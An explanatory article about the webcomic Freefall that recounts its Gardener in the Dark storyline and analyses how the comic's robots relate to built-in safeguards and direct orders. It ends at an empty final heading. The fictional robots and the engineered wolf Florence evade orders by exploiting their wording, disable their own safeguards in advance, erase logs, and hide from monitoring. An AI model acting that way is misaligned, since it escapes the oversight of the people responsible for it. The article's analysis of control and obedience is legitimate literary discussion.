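# The "Gardener in the Dark" Story in Mark Stanley's Webcomic Freefall

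## What is Freefall, and how do its robots come to have minds?

*Freefall* is a science-fiction comedy webcomic that the American cartoonist Mark Stanley has published since 1998. It is set on Jean, a planet that colonists are still terraforming, or making habitable for life from Earth. It follows a starship crew of three: an alien captain, a robot, and an engineer who is a genetically engineered wolf. Most strips end on a joke, but together they also tell a long story about the planet's robots, which the law treats as equipment, and about a program that would destroy the minds of some 450 million of them.

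Stanley ran the strip in a fanzine called *Yarf!* before it moved to the web, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stanley, Mark*. The first web instalment went up on 30 March 1998, according to William Stoddard's review *Freefall* (2014). TV Tropes, a fan wiki, traces the title to Lois McMaster Bujold's novel *Falling Free*, which deals with the legal standing of an engineered people. Stoddard's *Mark Stanley’s Freefall, Chapter 1 explores the rights of robots with humor* reports that Stanley announced the end of Chapter One on 11 July 2016, and his *Robot rights, practical autonomy and character-driven comedy* (2022) numbers that chapter's last strip 2834. In 2017 the Libertarian Futurist Society, whose president is Stoddard, gave the strip a Special Prometheus Award. Stoddard reviews the comic with the society's politics in mind, which matters more for his interpretation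 than for his account of the plot.

The start date of Chapter Two is less certain. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 2019, but Stanley had not stopped drawing in between. Comicslate's *Freefall 2961* (2017), a page in a fan-hosted collection of transcripts, dates strip 2961 to 1 May 2017, which fits a pace of three strips a week from July 2016. The same pace puts strip 4,000 in December 2023, the month that TV Tropes gives. So 2019 cannot mark a return from a long break, though it may mark some other change. The encyclopedia still listed the strip as ongoing in January 2026.

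### Jean and the crew of the Savage Chicken

By Stoddard's figures, Jean has about 40,000 humans and 450 million robots, or more than 11,000 robots per person. Almost every question about robots in the comic is therefore also about the planet's economy and what a tiny human minority can safely ask of the robots.

Sam Starfall, the captain, belongs to a species of land-dwelling cephalopods that evolved intelligence as scavengers. He is the only one of his kind on the planet and wears a humanoid exoskeleton to get around. His native culture admires theft and trickery, so he thinks he is behaving well when he swindles someone. Helix, his robot companion, is childlike and loyal. According to WikiFur, another fan wiki, Helix describes his main function as picking things up, moving them and putting them down again.

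The ship's engineer, Florence Ambrose, is a Bowman's Wolf, a red wolf whose genes a company called Ecosystems Unlimited altered to give her human-level intelligence. According to WikiFur's *Bowman's Wolf*, the company was interested in a planet named Pfouts, where the native life has the wrong chemistry for humans to eat and full terraforming would cost too much. Its alternative was to give some of the native animals human-level intelligence and let them settle the planet. The wolves were a trial of the method on an animal from Earth. Fourteen prototypes came to term, three of them male, under a scientist named Dr. Bowman. The company then cancelled the project, but a series of "clerical errors" placed the pups with human families before it could dispose of them. Florence grew up in one of those families and, according to Fandom's *Florence Ambrose*, came to work for Sam through another clerical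 error, which Sam caused.

### Laws, safeguards and direct orders

Stanley borrows the rules for his artificial minds from Isaac Asimov, who first stated the Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround" in March 1942. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives the wording. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. A robot must therefore put human safety first, human orders second and its own survival last.

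Most of Jean's robots run on some version of these laws. So does Florence, although Stoddard describes her laws as sitting on top of a human-style way of thinking, which in turn sits on top of a wolf's brain. The comic calls such built-in constraints "safeguards". They push a mind to protect and obey humans. In minds of Dr. Bowman's design, the safeguards are one influence of fixed strength among the many that shape each decision, rather than a fixed rule. Learning adds other influences. Bowman describes the safeguards to Florence as "a constant neural weighting factor" in strip 2539, which appeared on 20 August 2014 and which Comicslate's *Freefall 2531* (2014) transcribes.

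Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards have a weight of 10 and everything else in a new mind also adds up to 10. The safeguards then supply half the influence on any decision. If experience later raises everything else to 90, they supply only a tenth. An engineer who inspected the safeguards would find them intact and no weaker than before, but they now affect decisions far less. In *Interview with Florence Ambrose*, a set of replies to readers that Stanley wrote in Florence's voice, she wonders whether the safeguards were only ever meant as training wheels.

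When a human gives a direct order, a safeguarded mind must carry it out, whatever it thinks of the order. It is also bound more by the order's wording than by what the human wants. In a scene that Stoddard singles out, Sam tricks the planet's mayor into saying "This is a direct order. Hit me with a pie!" in front of five artificial minds that have to obey her.

Only humans can give such orders, and the robots define "human" rigidly. Stoddard points out that neither Sam nor Florence fits the definition. Sam is the captain, but he cannot compel Florence, his engineer, who works for him out of loyalty. The First Law protects only humans, so it does not cover either of them.

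In a later strip (2963, 5 May 2017, in Comicslate's transcript), Florence and Winston Thurmad, a human, ask the police chief for advice about a future together. The chief first asks whether Winston has direct order authority over her, since that would raise "consent issues". He then asks whether Winston has administrator rights, meaning the power to change her settings. Florence answers no to both. Direct orders make a mind act against its will, while administrator rights let someone change the will itself, so a person with only administrator rights could still get obedience without giving an order.

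### Minds with owners

Florence thinks of Scott Ambrose, a son of the family that raised her, as a brother. Legally, she is his property, and any pups she had would belong to Ecosystems Unlimited, according to WikiFur. Winston broods over this in strip 1196 (on Comicslate's page *Freefall 1191*), asking himself how two people can share power equally when one of them "comes with a sales receipt".

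The robots are in the same position. When Florence suggests that they draw up their own laws and courts, one of them tells her, "Legally we're property" (strip 1462, transcribed in Comicslate's *Freefall 1461*). A few robots have no owner, because the owner died, went bankrupt or set them free, or because they bought themselves out of the scrap yard. Even these are in legal limbo, because the law has no provision for an artificial mind to own itself, according to the next strip.

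The ownership of Florence and the robots extends to their minds. Stoddard notes that humans may reprogram them or erase their memories, and he describes a sequence in which the company that made Florence takes her into custody and erases her recent memories. She keeps recognizing by smell that she has been somewhere she cannot remember, so she starts leaving herself Post-it notes.

It also extends to the end of a robot's working life. In strip 1466, again on Comicslate's page, a robot wakes from sleep mode to a notice that it has 32 days to report for decommissioning. It runs a small program on its own clock and gets 256 days instead. The joke shows that robots on Jean have good reason to worry about being scrapped. According to strip 1193, the only guideline the robots ever received for dealing with one another was "Protect your own existence". One robot explains that this is a bad first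 thought for a machine that has just found the plant building its replacement, particularly if the machine can throw asteroids.

### The factory by the lake

The robots know only part of how they came to have minds. Florence hears what they know at one of their meetings, in strips 1411 to 1420, which probably ran around spring 2007, judging by the strip's usual pace. Comicslate's *Freefall 1411* has the full dialogue.

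Before the colonists left home, a factory was built beside a lake on Jean. It then suffered a fire, a flood, an explosion, another flood and another fire. Eventually it could make simple electronics, and one of the robots marvels that the most advanced video game in production was *Donkey Kong*. The colonists knew this and voted to launch on schedule anyway.

Once there, the colonists nearly managed to repair the factory, but it was no longer precise enough to make its original product. They went back to an earlier model of neural net, the network of artificial neurons that serves as a robot's brain, because in theory a factory could build it within wider tolerances (strip 1412). The finished nets didn't work, even though every stage of production did. The colonists never found the cause. They lacked the tools and expertise to deal with such a subtle fault, and one engineer compared the job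 to repairing a butterfly's wing blindfolded, with a hammer.

Florence then asks whether the colony's engineers lengthened the neural fibres. The artificial neurons on Jean turn out to be five to fifty times longer than standard, depending on the section of the brain. She finds this incredible because, as strip 1416 explains, longer neurons reach more neighbours and make more connections, and a net with too many connections ought to "randomize", its signals turning into noise. Something must have prevented this, but nobody at the meeting knows what, because the engineers were brilliant at solving problems but poor at documenting their solutions.

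The colony could not explain why factory one succeeded, so it copied the whole factory, as real manufacturers sometimes do. Factories four and five are exact duplicates of factory one and produce the same kind of net. Factories two and three were not exact duplicates, and strip 1415 calls them "expensive learning experiences". As a result, nobody on the planet fully understands the production lines that make Jean's robots. According to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Freefall*, the robots' brains follow a design meant for colonists, not workers.

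### Thirty to fifty percent

Florence now has a guess, and she tests it with two questions. She asks the age of the youngest robot in the room and learns that it has been on line for twenty-one years. She then asks whether every robot present has had about 30 to 50 percent of its neural net shut down and go inactive. In Comicslate's transcript of strip 1416, the answer is a shouted yes, followed by a plea to hear that this is not planned obsolescence. The robots had naturally concluded that their makers built them to fail and that the failure had begun.

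She then asks whether their thoughts were clearer after the shutdown and, strange as it sounds, they were. She tells the robots that they have been through neural pruning, a normal stage of growth in which a maturing net closes down its surplus connections and works better as a result. This also answers her own question about the fibres. The long neurons do make far too many connections, and the net later sheds the excess.

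Pruning also happens in real human brains, which form many more connections early in life than they keep, although it continues well beyond the age of five that Florence gives for it in the Stanley interview. Her own pruning came at thirteen. Until then she walked on all fours, scored around 80 on a human intelligence scale and attended a school with disabled students, expecting to become a helper dog. She says that afterwards "things started making sense", and she moved to an ordinary school and later trained as an engineer. She can therefore reassure the robots from experience, which none of their human owners had thought to do.

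The pattern of the shutdown bothers her, though, and in strip 1419 she realizes why: "It's a copy. The colonists copied." She compares the firing of a robot's net with that of a biological brain as each responds to the same standard verbal test. The two patterns are close in Wernicke's area, a region involved in understanding speech, and they match exactly once she corrects for a robot's brain being square and an animal's being rounded. The comic shows only one region and one test, which would be weak evidence in a laboratory, but the pruning supports the same conclusion and the story treats the matter as settled.

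The robots' minds are thus only partly an accident. Fire and flood forced the colonists to abandon the standard design, and nobody seems to have set out to give a labour force the capacity to grow up. But somebody chose to model the replacement on a living brain, which matures whether or not its owner has planned for it. As it matures, it takes in new influences, and by Bowman's account each one reduces the safeguards' share in the next decision. In Comicslate's transcript of strip 2964, the police chief adds that early colonists took robots into their homes to help raise the children. When a child moved out, a family robot usually went too, and its pruning began just as both were meeting new people.

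Most of the planet's robots have not reached that stage. In the interview, Stanley has Florence say that only the robots from factory one, which never produced very much, are old enough to have gone through pruning. The great majority come from factories four and five and are still in what she calls the "puppy dog" phase. She expects things to become "interesting" when they leave it, which will require their nets to shut down a large part of themselves. Losing surplus connections makes a net think better, but pruning that continues past that point destroys the mind. The robots at the meeting hug Florence when they learn that they are not dying, but the program called Gardener in the Dark later makes the danger real by exploiting this weakness.

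## What does Gardener in the Dark do, and how is it stopped?

Gardener in the Dark was originally meant to protect the colonists if Jean's robots ever turned on them. The program would damage the robots' neural nets until they could no longer do their jobs. TV Tropes, which gives the fullest outline of this storyline, describes it as a "last-ditch safeguard", because the planet is unfinished and cannot yet support its people without robots.

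The program takes neural pruning, the normal shutdown of surplus connections in a maturing net, past the point where it helps. The version "improved" by Mr. Kornada, an executive at Ecosystems Unlimited, prunes so aggressively that it destroys the robot's original personality, according to TV Tropes, and leaves the robot barely able to function. It is hard to tell how much gentler the original version was, since it also left robots unable to work, but it may have pruned less. When Dvorak, a robot inventor, gets hold of the code, he immediately notices that a weak, temporary version would make a robot drunk. Max Post, a human who tries to teach robots morality, asks him to help solve this crisis before he creates another.

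The robots in the comic are not comforted by the idea that a pruned mind could be restored from a backup. According to TV Tropes' summary of their view, a robot has still died even if an exact copy of it exists somewhere else.

### Kornada's fraud

Kornada wanted to be the richest person on Jean. Stoddard stresses that the scheme was one executive's way to enrich himself, not corporate policy, and that another executive opposed it. He praises Stanley for avoiding straw-man villains, and the company does seem more careless than wicked. Kornada could not have got far if his colleagues had checked a few simple things.

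Kornada got his chance when Mr. Ishiguro, the company's chief financial officer, left the planet and Kornada took over his department. In strip 2969 (19 May 2017), which Comicslate transcribes, Ishiguro explains that Kornada is his uncle through an arranged marriage between their families. Ishiguro's aunt, who stayed twenty light years away, regrets only "that she could not send him further".

Ishiguro also left behind a robot named Clippy, who he had hoped would inspire his uncle "to develop a work ethic", as he says in strip 2743, transcribed in Comicslate's *Freefall 2741*. That strip probably ran in December 2015, judging by the comic's usual pace. Kornada told Clippy that Ishiguro was dead so that Clippy would take orders from him instead, and Clippy believed him. Much later, Ishiguro asks Clippy to think about what happened to the company's share price on the day of the supposed death.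 It rose, which Clippy realizes makes little sense for a company that had just lost its chief financial officer. Clippy could have caught the lie with public information, but he had no reason to check and nobody else to ask.

Once Clippy's obedience was secured, Kornada only had to say what he wanted. TV Tropes compares this to strip 1228, where Sam announces that he plans to become rich and famous and leaves Florence "the easy bit of working out the details". Jean's robots are legally property, but they hold money in bank accounts. Clippy planned a software patch that would move all of that money into particular divisions of Ecosystems Unlimited. Kornada would invest in those divisions just beforehand and profit when the money arrived. The scheme would also destroy the robots' minds, leaving them unable to ask about the missing money.

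Banks monitor artificial minds' accounts in real time because any human could give a robot a direct order to hand over everything it has. A police officer who explains this to Florence adds that nobody seems likely to fix this giant security hole soon. The monitoring is suited to catching a thief who orders one robot to empty one account, but Kornada's transfer would have come as a software update to every robot at once, from a company that was entitled to send updates.

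The sums involved also made it easy to buy help. Clippy paid a million credits to Varroa, who works for the company, and 20 million each to a couple who unloaded a plane at a secret polar base. If, for illustration, the average robot had saved only ten credits, the 450 million robots would have held 4.5 billion, more than a hundred times the 41 million spent on these bribes. Florence was the exception, turning down Clippy's offer of a million doggy treats.

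Finally, Kornada fired a programmer who had helped develop the altered program, so that he could blame a disgruntled former employee if anything went wrong. But the programmer had recorded Kornada's orders.

### Who had approved it?

Florence tried to warn Bill Raibert, another executive at the company, but he brushed her off. He knew that a program was going out and that Ishiguro had approved it, but Ishiguro had approved a different program from the one Kornada was about to release. Florence asked Raibert whether he had met Mr. Kornada. He had, and after a moment's thought he admitted, "It is possible that we have a problem here."

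Raibert had been confident only because he trusted the person who signed. Nobody seems to have compared the released code with the code Ishiguro had seen, so Ishiguro's approval still applied to a program that no longer did what he had approved. Ishiguro was off the planet and unlikely to notice the change. Raibert is probably the executive Stoddard has in mind as Kornada's opponent, since TV Tropes describes him as honest, but he opposed Kornada only because an engineer with no authority in the company asked him an awkward question.

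Many other people had reasons not to ask about the program. Robots vastly outnumber humans on Jean and were outgrowing their original programming. TV Tropes reports that many humans, along with one robot, feared that the robots would become a threat. These people chose to overlook the program. A safeguard against robots sounds cautious, and someone who already fears robots is unlikely to check closely whether it is too strong.

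### Florence runs out of legal routes

Florence respects the law and turns to sabotage only after realizing she has no legal way to block the release. The comic jokes about how little protection the robots have from Kornada. When Florence asks about the planet's military, she learns that it is one man, who is on vacation until after the weekend.

Her opponents nearly stopped her by accident when someone put out false news that the release had been delayed, which might well have persuaded her to wait. She never heard it because Kornada had tried to dispose of her in a dumpster, so she went ahead. This is a good joke about Kornada, but it also means that 450 million minds survived partly because the only person acting to save them missed the false report.

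She could not ask the robots for help. Their safeguards would have made them stop her, presumably because she was about to interfere with a measure humans had put in place to protect themselves. Robots on Jean are also connected to the planet's network nearly all the time, and others can see through their eyes, so a robot that knew her plan might have given it away without meaning to. When she tried to explain the situation to Sam, he cut her short with his own version: "Bad program needs to be stopped. Don't mention it near anything electronic."

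Florence therefore asked three robot friends, Sawtooth, Qwerty and Dvorak, to meet her somewhere with no network access. She persuaded them to disable their own motors until midnight, and only then told them where she was going. The disabled motors kept them from stopping her, and the lack of network access meant they might survive if she failed and the program spread.

The robots had to give up the ability to move before learning her plan, while they were still free to decide. Once they knew it, their safeguards would have left them no choice. TV Tropes lists the scene under appeals to someone's own good, which it calls the easiest way around a robot's constraints. Her friends agreed without knowing the main reason for her request. This was probably the most honest bargain she could have offered them, because knowing her plan would have forced them to guard her.

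Florence has safeguards too, yet she was able to act against Kornada. In Comicslate's transcript of strip 2536 (13 August 2014), Dr. Bowman, who designed her brain, tells her when they meet that she turned against humans. She denies it and asks whether she is broken. He says no, but that he had hoped humans would take "a generation or two" to find out that she could do it.

### The word "Gardener"

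Florence got the idea for her first attack while talking with Dvorak, when she realized how easily a robot's software can replace one word with another. She added "Gardener" to the words blocked by the profanity filter in Jean's robots, and the program did not go out. Presumably the filter treated the program's name as an obscenity, so robots could not receive anything labelled with it.

The filter was a clever choice because it was already installed and nobody thought of it as a security system. But it only blocked a name, so it could delay the program only until someone renamed it. Clippy at first took the failure for an error. After several more attempts and some research, he concluded that someone was blocking him, and he quoted the line from Ian Fleming's *Goldfinger* that once is happenstance, twice is coincidence and the third time is enemy action.

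Florence had also made changes that Clippy could not simply undo. In a passage quoted by TV Tropes, he says that going back to the earlier version of the system would open security holes, while going forward would bring unknown code into the company's programs. Either choice required someone to stop and check the software, so Clippy gave her changes the careful attention that nobody in the company had given to Kornada's.

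Florence had planned for a group of programmers at Ecosystems Unlimited who were determined to see the release succeed. Only one programmer was working on it, and that programmer was thoroughly disgruntled. This was lucky for Florence, but it also meant that a single unhappy employee was handling a change to 450 million minds, with no colleague to notice if something was wrong.

The company did have a test robot for the program. TV Tropes describes it as so literal about rules that Sam can talk his way around it. The wiki describes another exchange, probably with the same robot. Its programming forbids it to obey anyone who is not human. Florence, who is not human, tells it *not* to answer her questions. Staying silent would mean obeying her, so it has to answer. Sam then tells it not to treat the two of them as humans, so by the same logic it has to treat them as humans and do as they say.

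If this was the only robot on which anyone had tried the program, it was a poor test. A few of Jean's robots have already been through natural pruning and most have not, so the program might affect the two groups differently. A robot that applies its rules this mechanically would also be a bad guide to what other robots could lose. Even if the program ran without errors, the test might not have shown whether the robot was still the same person afterwards.

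### Evidence and motive

Stopping the release did not prove who was behind it. In strip 2144 (27 January 2012), transcribed in Comicslate's *Freefall 2144* (2012), Florence is preparing to see the mayor. She has a copy of the command log, which lists the orders given but contains no names. Because it is a copy, it also lacks the digital certificates that would prove where the orders came from, and a robot has erased the original.

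Florence remembers seeing this robot in a fusion plant. Robots on Jean have to connect regularly to a "dream machine", which compresses the day's memories for long-term storage, or new memories begin to overwrite them. She searches the archive and finds that the robot "erased the logs, but not his memory of erasing the logs". The cover-up fails because the person giving the orders had not considered this second record. Florence attributes her deviousness to having spent almost a month around Sam.

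The evidence did not convince the mayor at first, and she gave Florence direct orders, including one that kept her in the dog pound. Meanwhile, the robots learned of the program. One of them walks around with a sign that spells "EOF" ("end of file") in binary, a robot's version of "the end is nigh".

Sam worked out why anyone would want to do this. While he was puzzling over Kornada's plan, Qwerty and Helix began to argue about a stuffed animal, and Qwerty told Helix he couldn't have it because it was Qwerty's. Florence had been treating the program as a danger to the robots' minds, but the quarrel reminded Sam that the robots also had belongings, and that someone might be after those.

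In strip 2413, which would have run in October 2013 at the comic's usual pace, Sam tells Qwerty that he objects to the scheme on professional grounds, because it is inefficient and amateurish. According to TV Tropes, he admires the ambition of robbing hundreds of millions of robots but will not accept killing them, because a living victim can be robbed again. Qwerty is horrified that this makes sense to him. "The tentacled horror from beyond my stars spoke," he says, and he calls Max Post to rescue him before he loses his grip on reality.

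Sam's argument holds even if Kornada cares only about himself. The robots' savings came from their work, and they would have gone on working and saving. Kornada would have collected the money once and wrecked the economy in which he meant to spend it. Either a conscience or a better understanding of where the money came from would have stopped him. TV Tropes lists mind control, slavery and murder among the things Sam will not do, but he prefers to argue against them from a thief's point of view.

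By custom, a robot gives 2 percent of its remaining running time to anyone who saves it from destruction. Sam, the planet's best-known criminal, had saved nearly all of them, so the robots now owed him billions of hours of assistance. Nobody had expected one person to save so many, least of all Sam. Dvorak laments that a system meant to promote good could go "so disastrously awry".

### Kornada on trial

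When the police came for Kornada, a crowd of robots turned up ready to explain exactly what he had done, thinking they were praising his heroism. He ordered them to defend him, so they went to look for a lawyer while the officers carried on with the arrest. Kornada was used to escaping blame, and the police chief compared questioning him to trying to grip a puff of smoke. But this time the programmer's recordings contradicted Kornada's story about a disgruntled employee.

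Jean has so few people that it is hard to give Kornada a fair trial. The mayor acts as judge because the planet's only other judge is far too eager to punish him. Nobody on Jean can serve on the jury because everyone knows about the case. In strip 2919 (23 January 2017), transcribed in Comicslate's *Freefall 2919* (2017), the court arranges to send the proceedings over a secure channel to the twelve crew members of a ship that mines water in space, who will deliver the verdict. Kornada refuses to take part until someone brings him a more comfortable chair.

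Kornada represented himself, assisted by a robot named Blunt. According to TV Tropes, they argued that Kornada was too foolish to be a deliberate threat and that the real danger came from the machines that had given him directions. When the prosecution said that ignorance was no excuse, Kornada replied that he hadn't known that. The defence is stronger than it sounds, because Clippy designed the fraud and Kornada may never have understood how it worked. But Clippy designed it because Kornada had told him to and had lied to him about who Clippy's owner was.

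By strip 3031 (13 October 2017), Kornada is doing community service, a mild sentence for an attempt to destroy 450 million minds (Comicslate, *Freefall 3031*, 2017). He asks an officer where he would go if he refused to work there, and learns that the other judge wants to send him to a plant that makes chlorine trifluoride, a chemical that can set fire to concrete. Having learned that its molecule has only four atoms, he wonders how difficult four atoms could be.

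### Clippy and the closet

Clippy carried out the plan, but he was also one of its victims. He kept trying to release the program and secretly flew to the polar base to do it. The people he hired knew that he could not lie if a human ordered him to tell the truth, so they told him to hide in a closet on the plane. He could then truthfully say that he had been hiding there, without mentioning that the flight was his. The police eventually dismantled him. When Ishiguro returns in strip 2743, he learns that his robot is "deactivated and in police custody" and replies that Clippy is a good robot.

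Before reactivating Clippy, the police chief took every precaution to keep him from harming himself. The chief let Ishiguro meet Clippy alone in a sealed white room that blocked all electronic signals, even though this gave Ishiguro a chance to delete evidence that might incriminate him. Clippy saw the white void and the owner he believed dead, and concluded that he had died too. According to TV Tropes, he took off his frown and turned it upside down. He asked for time to think, and Ishiguro told him he had earned a vacation. When Clippy also asked about back pay, Ishiguro said Clippy now had a very good chance of a full recovery. Ishiguro later decided to adopt him into the family.

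After calming Clippy down and making a backup of him, Florence and Dvorak consider what he is. Clippy is a failsafe robot, equipped with software weapons in case other robots become dangerous. While those weapons are running, most robots and cameras cannot see him. Dvorak points out that a failsafe has to work if it is ever needed, and that engineers build more than one of anything that has to work. There must therefore be others like Clippy, and finding one will be a matter of luck until somebody understands the software that hides them.

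A spare failsafe robot protects the colony if the first breaks down, but it is also a second weapon to keep track of and a second mind that might believe the wrong person. The spare has been switched off throughout the crisis and knows nothing about it. TV Tropes suggests that it might release the safeguard immediately if someone wakes it.

Florence hopes that the humans in charge of these robots are taking their responsibilities seriously. The scene then moves to Raibert, the honest executive, who has forgotten that he has one of the robots. "One of these days, I have got to clean out this closet," he says. A second Clippy stands behind the junk, with a sign around his neck warning people to activate him only if they really need to.

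## Why does the comic distrust built-in obedience?

The second Clippy would presumably obey whoever woke him, just as the first obeyed Kornada. Raibert has forgotten about the robot in his closet, but according to TV Tropes, he realizes that making intelligent robots follow anyone in authority, however bad the order, has "created a force multiplier for stupidity". Human staff can limit the damage a foolish executive does by refusing to help him, but Kornada had one very capable helper who could not refuse.

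The science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, in a review that a fan reposted on a blog, judged that Stanley had thought out much of his version of the Three Laws better than Asimov had. Stoddard, who began reading the strip because of Pournelle's praise, calls its treatment of the laws' logic "sometimes more ingenious than Asimov's". Neither argues the comparison in detail, but many of Asimov's robot stories are puzzles about conflicting or altered laws, whereas the safeguards in *Freefall* often work as their designers intended and still do harm.

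### Orders to feel and believe

The comic's most unpleasant direct order is meant to be soothing. The mayor sees that Florence is terrified of her and says, "You like me. You trust me. You want to make me happy." When she asks whether that is better, Florence answers, "Emotionally, much better. Intellectually, I think I'm screaming."

The mayor treats Florence's fear as a fault in a machine and corrects it with an order. She can then no longer tell from Florence's manner whether Florence trusts her, because the order produced the friendliness.

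Orders can change beliefs too. Clippy testifies that he expected Kornada could handle any bad consequences of releasing Gardener in the Dark, because Kornada had ordered him to expect it. Once that order no longer binds him, someone asks whether he still believes it, and he replies that he still believes Kornada believed it. The joke, which TV Tropes records, also helps explain the crisis, because Clippy was doing the planning and had no reason to plan for a disaster that he had to assume Kornada would deal with.

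An order that Florence cannot carry out causes a different kind of trouble. In strip 1518 she fails to notice an emu with a datapad and blames the strain of being unable to follow direct orders. "My thoughts get so fractured," she says, and she misses things she would otherwise have caught. The compulsion evidently persists even when she cannot act on it. This makes her a worse engineer, most likely when circumstances have already made somebody's instructions impossible.

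Florence explains her fear of orders to Henri, the chief of operations at a secret base at Jean's south pole. She would chew off her own fingers or try to destroy all the turtles in the world if he told her to. Henri begins to say that her safeguards would prevent her from killing the turtles, but then concludes, "Nuts, you would do it," because killing turtles doesn't hurt humans and she would be following an order.

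### Getting round the wording

A direct order depends on what a human says, so anyone who can influence what that person says can use that person's authority. Sam cannot command the artificial minds around the mayor, so he tricks her into ordering them to hit her with pies. They have to obey the order even though she still doesn't want to be hit.

Kornada uses the robots' duty to protect humans in the same way, with a much nastier result. After Florence saves his life during a hurricane, he takes her radio headset and fakes a heart attack so that he can get to a meeting he admits is pointless. The robots on the scene have to rush him away and leave her in freezing water, where she can expect to live about twenty minutes. The First Law requires them to put a human who might be dying ahead of a wolf who certainly is, and they have no way to give her claim any weight.

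Sam gets even by using the same duty. According to TV Tropes, he persuades Dvorak and Qwerty that a man who has had a heart attack belongs in a hospital. They take Kornada there by force, and he misses his meeting. Sam also talks Florence into helping him make exploding cigars for the mayor, arguing that smoking is bad for her and that the cigars will make her want to quit. The mayor has just treated Florence like a toaster, which probably makes Florence more willing to accept the argument.

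Robots learn to do this without Sam's help. Edge, a rude and resentful robot, disobeys orders he dislikes by finding a way that disobeying protects humans. He calls Blunt, who later assists Kornada at his trial, "the most law-abiding saboteur I've ever encountered". Blunt notices that robots are under orders not to harm other robots, but that no order protects the factories that make them.

Florence's own evasions are gentler. When the mayor orders her to stay in the dog pound, she stays and builds a nuclear fusion test reactor, since the mayor never said she couldn't. When the mayor orders her to be silent, she cannot speak until Sam gets around the order by what he calls "putting human inertia to work". He sends the mayor a long, infuriating message which mentions that they will assume she has cancelled the order unless she says otherwise. The mayor writes back in a rage and forgets to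 say otherwise.

These tricks are funny, and several prevent an injustice, but they also show that the safeguards are unreliable. Someone clever enough can describe almost any act as protection. A mind that resents its orders has good reason to learn how, and an inspector would find that it had never broken a rule. Humans then have neither reliable obedience nor an open refusal they could argue with.

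### Puppies, factories and minorities

Some of the worst cases need no trickery, because the safeguards protect only humans. Max Post, who tries to teach robots morality, asks Raibert what would stop a robot from kicking a puppy if a human ordered it to. Raibert thinks robots should do as humans tell them, which assumes that humans will give decent orders. He concedes that only the work of people like Max would stop it.

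A company that added a rule about puppies would then need one about turtles, and it would need one about robots, which it had clearly not considered. Even a sensible rule can turn out badly when it is the only one. In strip 1193, the advice to "protect your own existence" endangered any factory building a robot's replacement. In Comicslate's transcript, the robots hope Florence can tell them how to treat their own kind, because she is the only artificial mind they know that had a childhood. Without such lessons, a robot has nothing to weigh against the rule when it faces replacement.

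Self-preservation does not even keep robots out of a war. In another storyline, robots from rival factories prepare to fight each other, but the trip would drain their power packs. Many give up their packs so that a smaller force can travel the whole way. According to TV Tropes, the robots could easily have wrecked one or both factories if nobody had stopped the war.

Blunt is more worried about humans. He asks Sawtooth, one of Florence's robot friends, whether a normally functioning robot with Dr. Bowman's neural design can intentionally harm a human. Sawtooth says it can, but only to prevent greater harm to other humans. Blunt then asks who decides what counts as greater harm, and what would stop a majority of humans from turning the robots against a minority. Humans could do this without an attack by ordering the robots to stop assisting a particular group economically.

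This argument is stronger than the ones Blunt's allies usually make. Robots do most of the work on the planet, so people could lose their livelihoods if no robot would help them. The First Law also forbids harm through inaction, but it would be hard to say when slower repairs or fewer deliveries became harm. An order could therefore ruin people through many small refusals, none of which would look like an attack.

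Blunt's remedy is to remove the robots, so he regards Gardener in the Dark as necessary and Kornada as a hero. But his argument counts at least as strongly against giving humans unchecked power to command robots. His scenario would be less likely if robots could refuse to help persecute a minority. Sawtooth privately wonders what about economics makes some people "so cheerfully sociopathic".

Florence makes this kind of calculation herself. In strip 2162 she says that there are more than 450 million robots and only fourteen Bowman's wolves, and that if she has to choose, she must choose the robots. She is offering to sacrifice her own people, including herself, which is very different from a majority sacrificing someone else. When a woman cites the needs of the many to justify helping kidnap Florence for money, her husband replies that this sounds very good "until you are designated one of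 the few".

Even a plan to free the robots by command has Blunt's problem. The mayor's assistant suggests electing a temporary dictator whose direct orders would give robots as much freedom as possible. Nobody else could override the dictator. Raibert advises adding a time delay and an auditor with veto power. After Kornada, Raibert has reason to be wary of any instruction that reaches every robot at once.

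### The human maximizer

Florence finally hears the case against permanent obedience from Dr. Bowman, the scientist who designed her brain. To her surprise, he is a chimpanzee, the last of the intelligent chimps that humans engineered as weapons. He has seen what happens when humans design a mind for a single purpose. In the August 2014 strips that Comicslate transcribes, he tells her that he trained as a battlefield medic and had to club his patients unconscious before treating them, because wounded chimps go berserk. He took up neurology partly because he hoped to help himself.

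In strip 2537, Bowman starts from two thought experiments about machines that pursue a goal without limit. In the "grey goo" scenario, tiny self-copying machines consume everything around them. A "paperclip maximizer" is an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it tries to turn everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them. Bowman then asks what would come of a system of autonomous robots that *always* puts human desires first. Florence answers, "a human maximizer", and Bowman adds that this would be good news for humans and bad news for anything else.

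The argument holds even if humans aren't cruel. People want more room, comfort and food, and robots that gave these desires absolute priority would have no reason to spare a forest or leave a planet to its natives. Human desires differ from paperclips in one helpful way, since some humans want forests and would ask for them, but a forest would survive only as long as enough people kept asking. Florence makes a similar point to one of her captors, who thinks her respect for robots is a malfunction. She says that perhaps her creator realized his creations might one day meet a non-human intelligence, and didn't want them to greet it by trying to kill it.

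Sam has already met a small human maximizer, his own ship's computer. It tries to kill him because it considers anyone so stupid a danger to its makers and to humanity. Sam admits that he is stupid, but argues that comfortable humans would grow lazy without someone to disturb them, so his mischief helps keep the species fit. The computer is disgusted but accepts the logic and stops trying to kill him. He survives because he can show that he is useful to humans, which a less talkative alien might not have managed.

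Blunt gives a reason to doubt that the outcome would be good even for humans. He says robots can keep people fed, sheltered and entertained, but if humans are reduced to pets within the system, the safeguards have failed. A machine that satisfies every request could leave people with nothing to do or decide. This point supports Bowman's argument, but his argument doesn't depend on it because it is mainly about what would happen to everyone other than humans.

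The comic's alternative to built-in obedience is a mind that can notice when it has done enough. Later in the comic, robots are rushing about repairing and building things, and Sam asks what will stop them from building over the whole planet. Helix replies that they will see supply outpacing demand and do something else. Sam says he "had not considered that consciousness might be a safety feature."

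Consciousness may be the wrong name for it, since a simple program could also stop building when demand fell. Helix describes a robot that understands what the work is for and has other things it would like to do, which makes it much less likely to keep working for the sake of working. Florence is still cautious. When Sam suggests asking the robots to help her species, which has a dangerously small gene pool of fourteen members, she points out that robots have learned to seek the highest production with the best efficiency. She says she wants more out of life than her "reproductive system operating at maximum capacity".

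### A fixed weight in a growing mind

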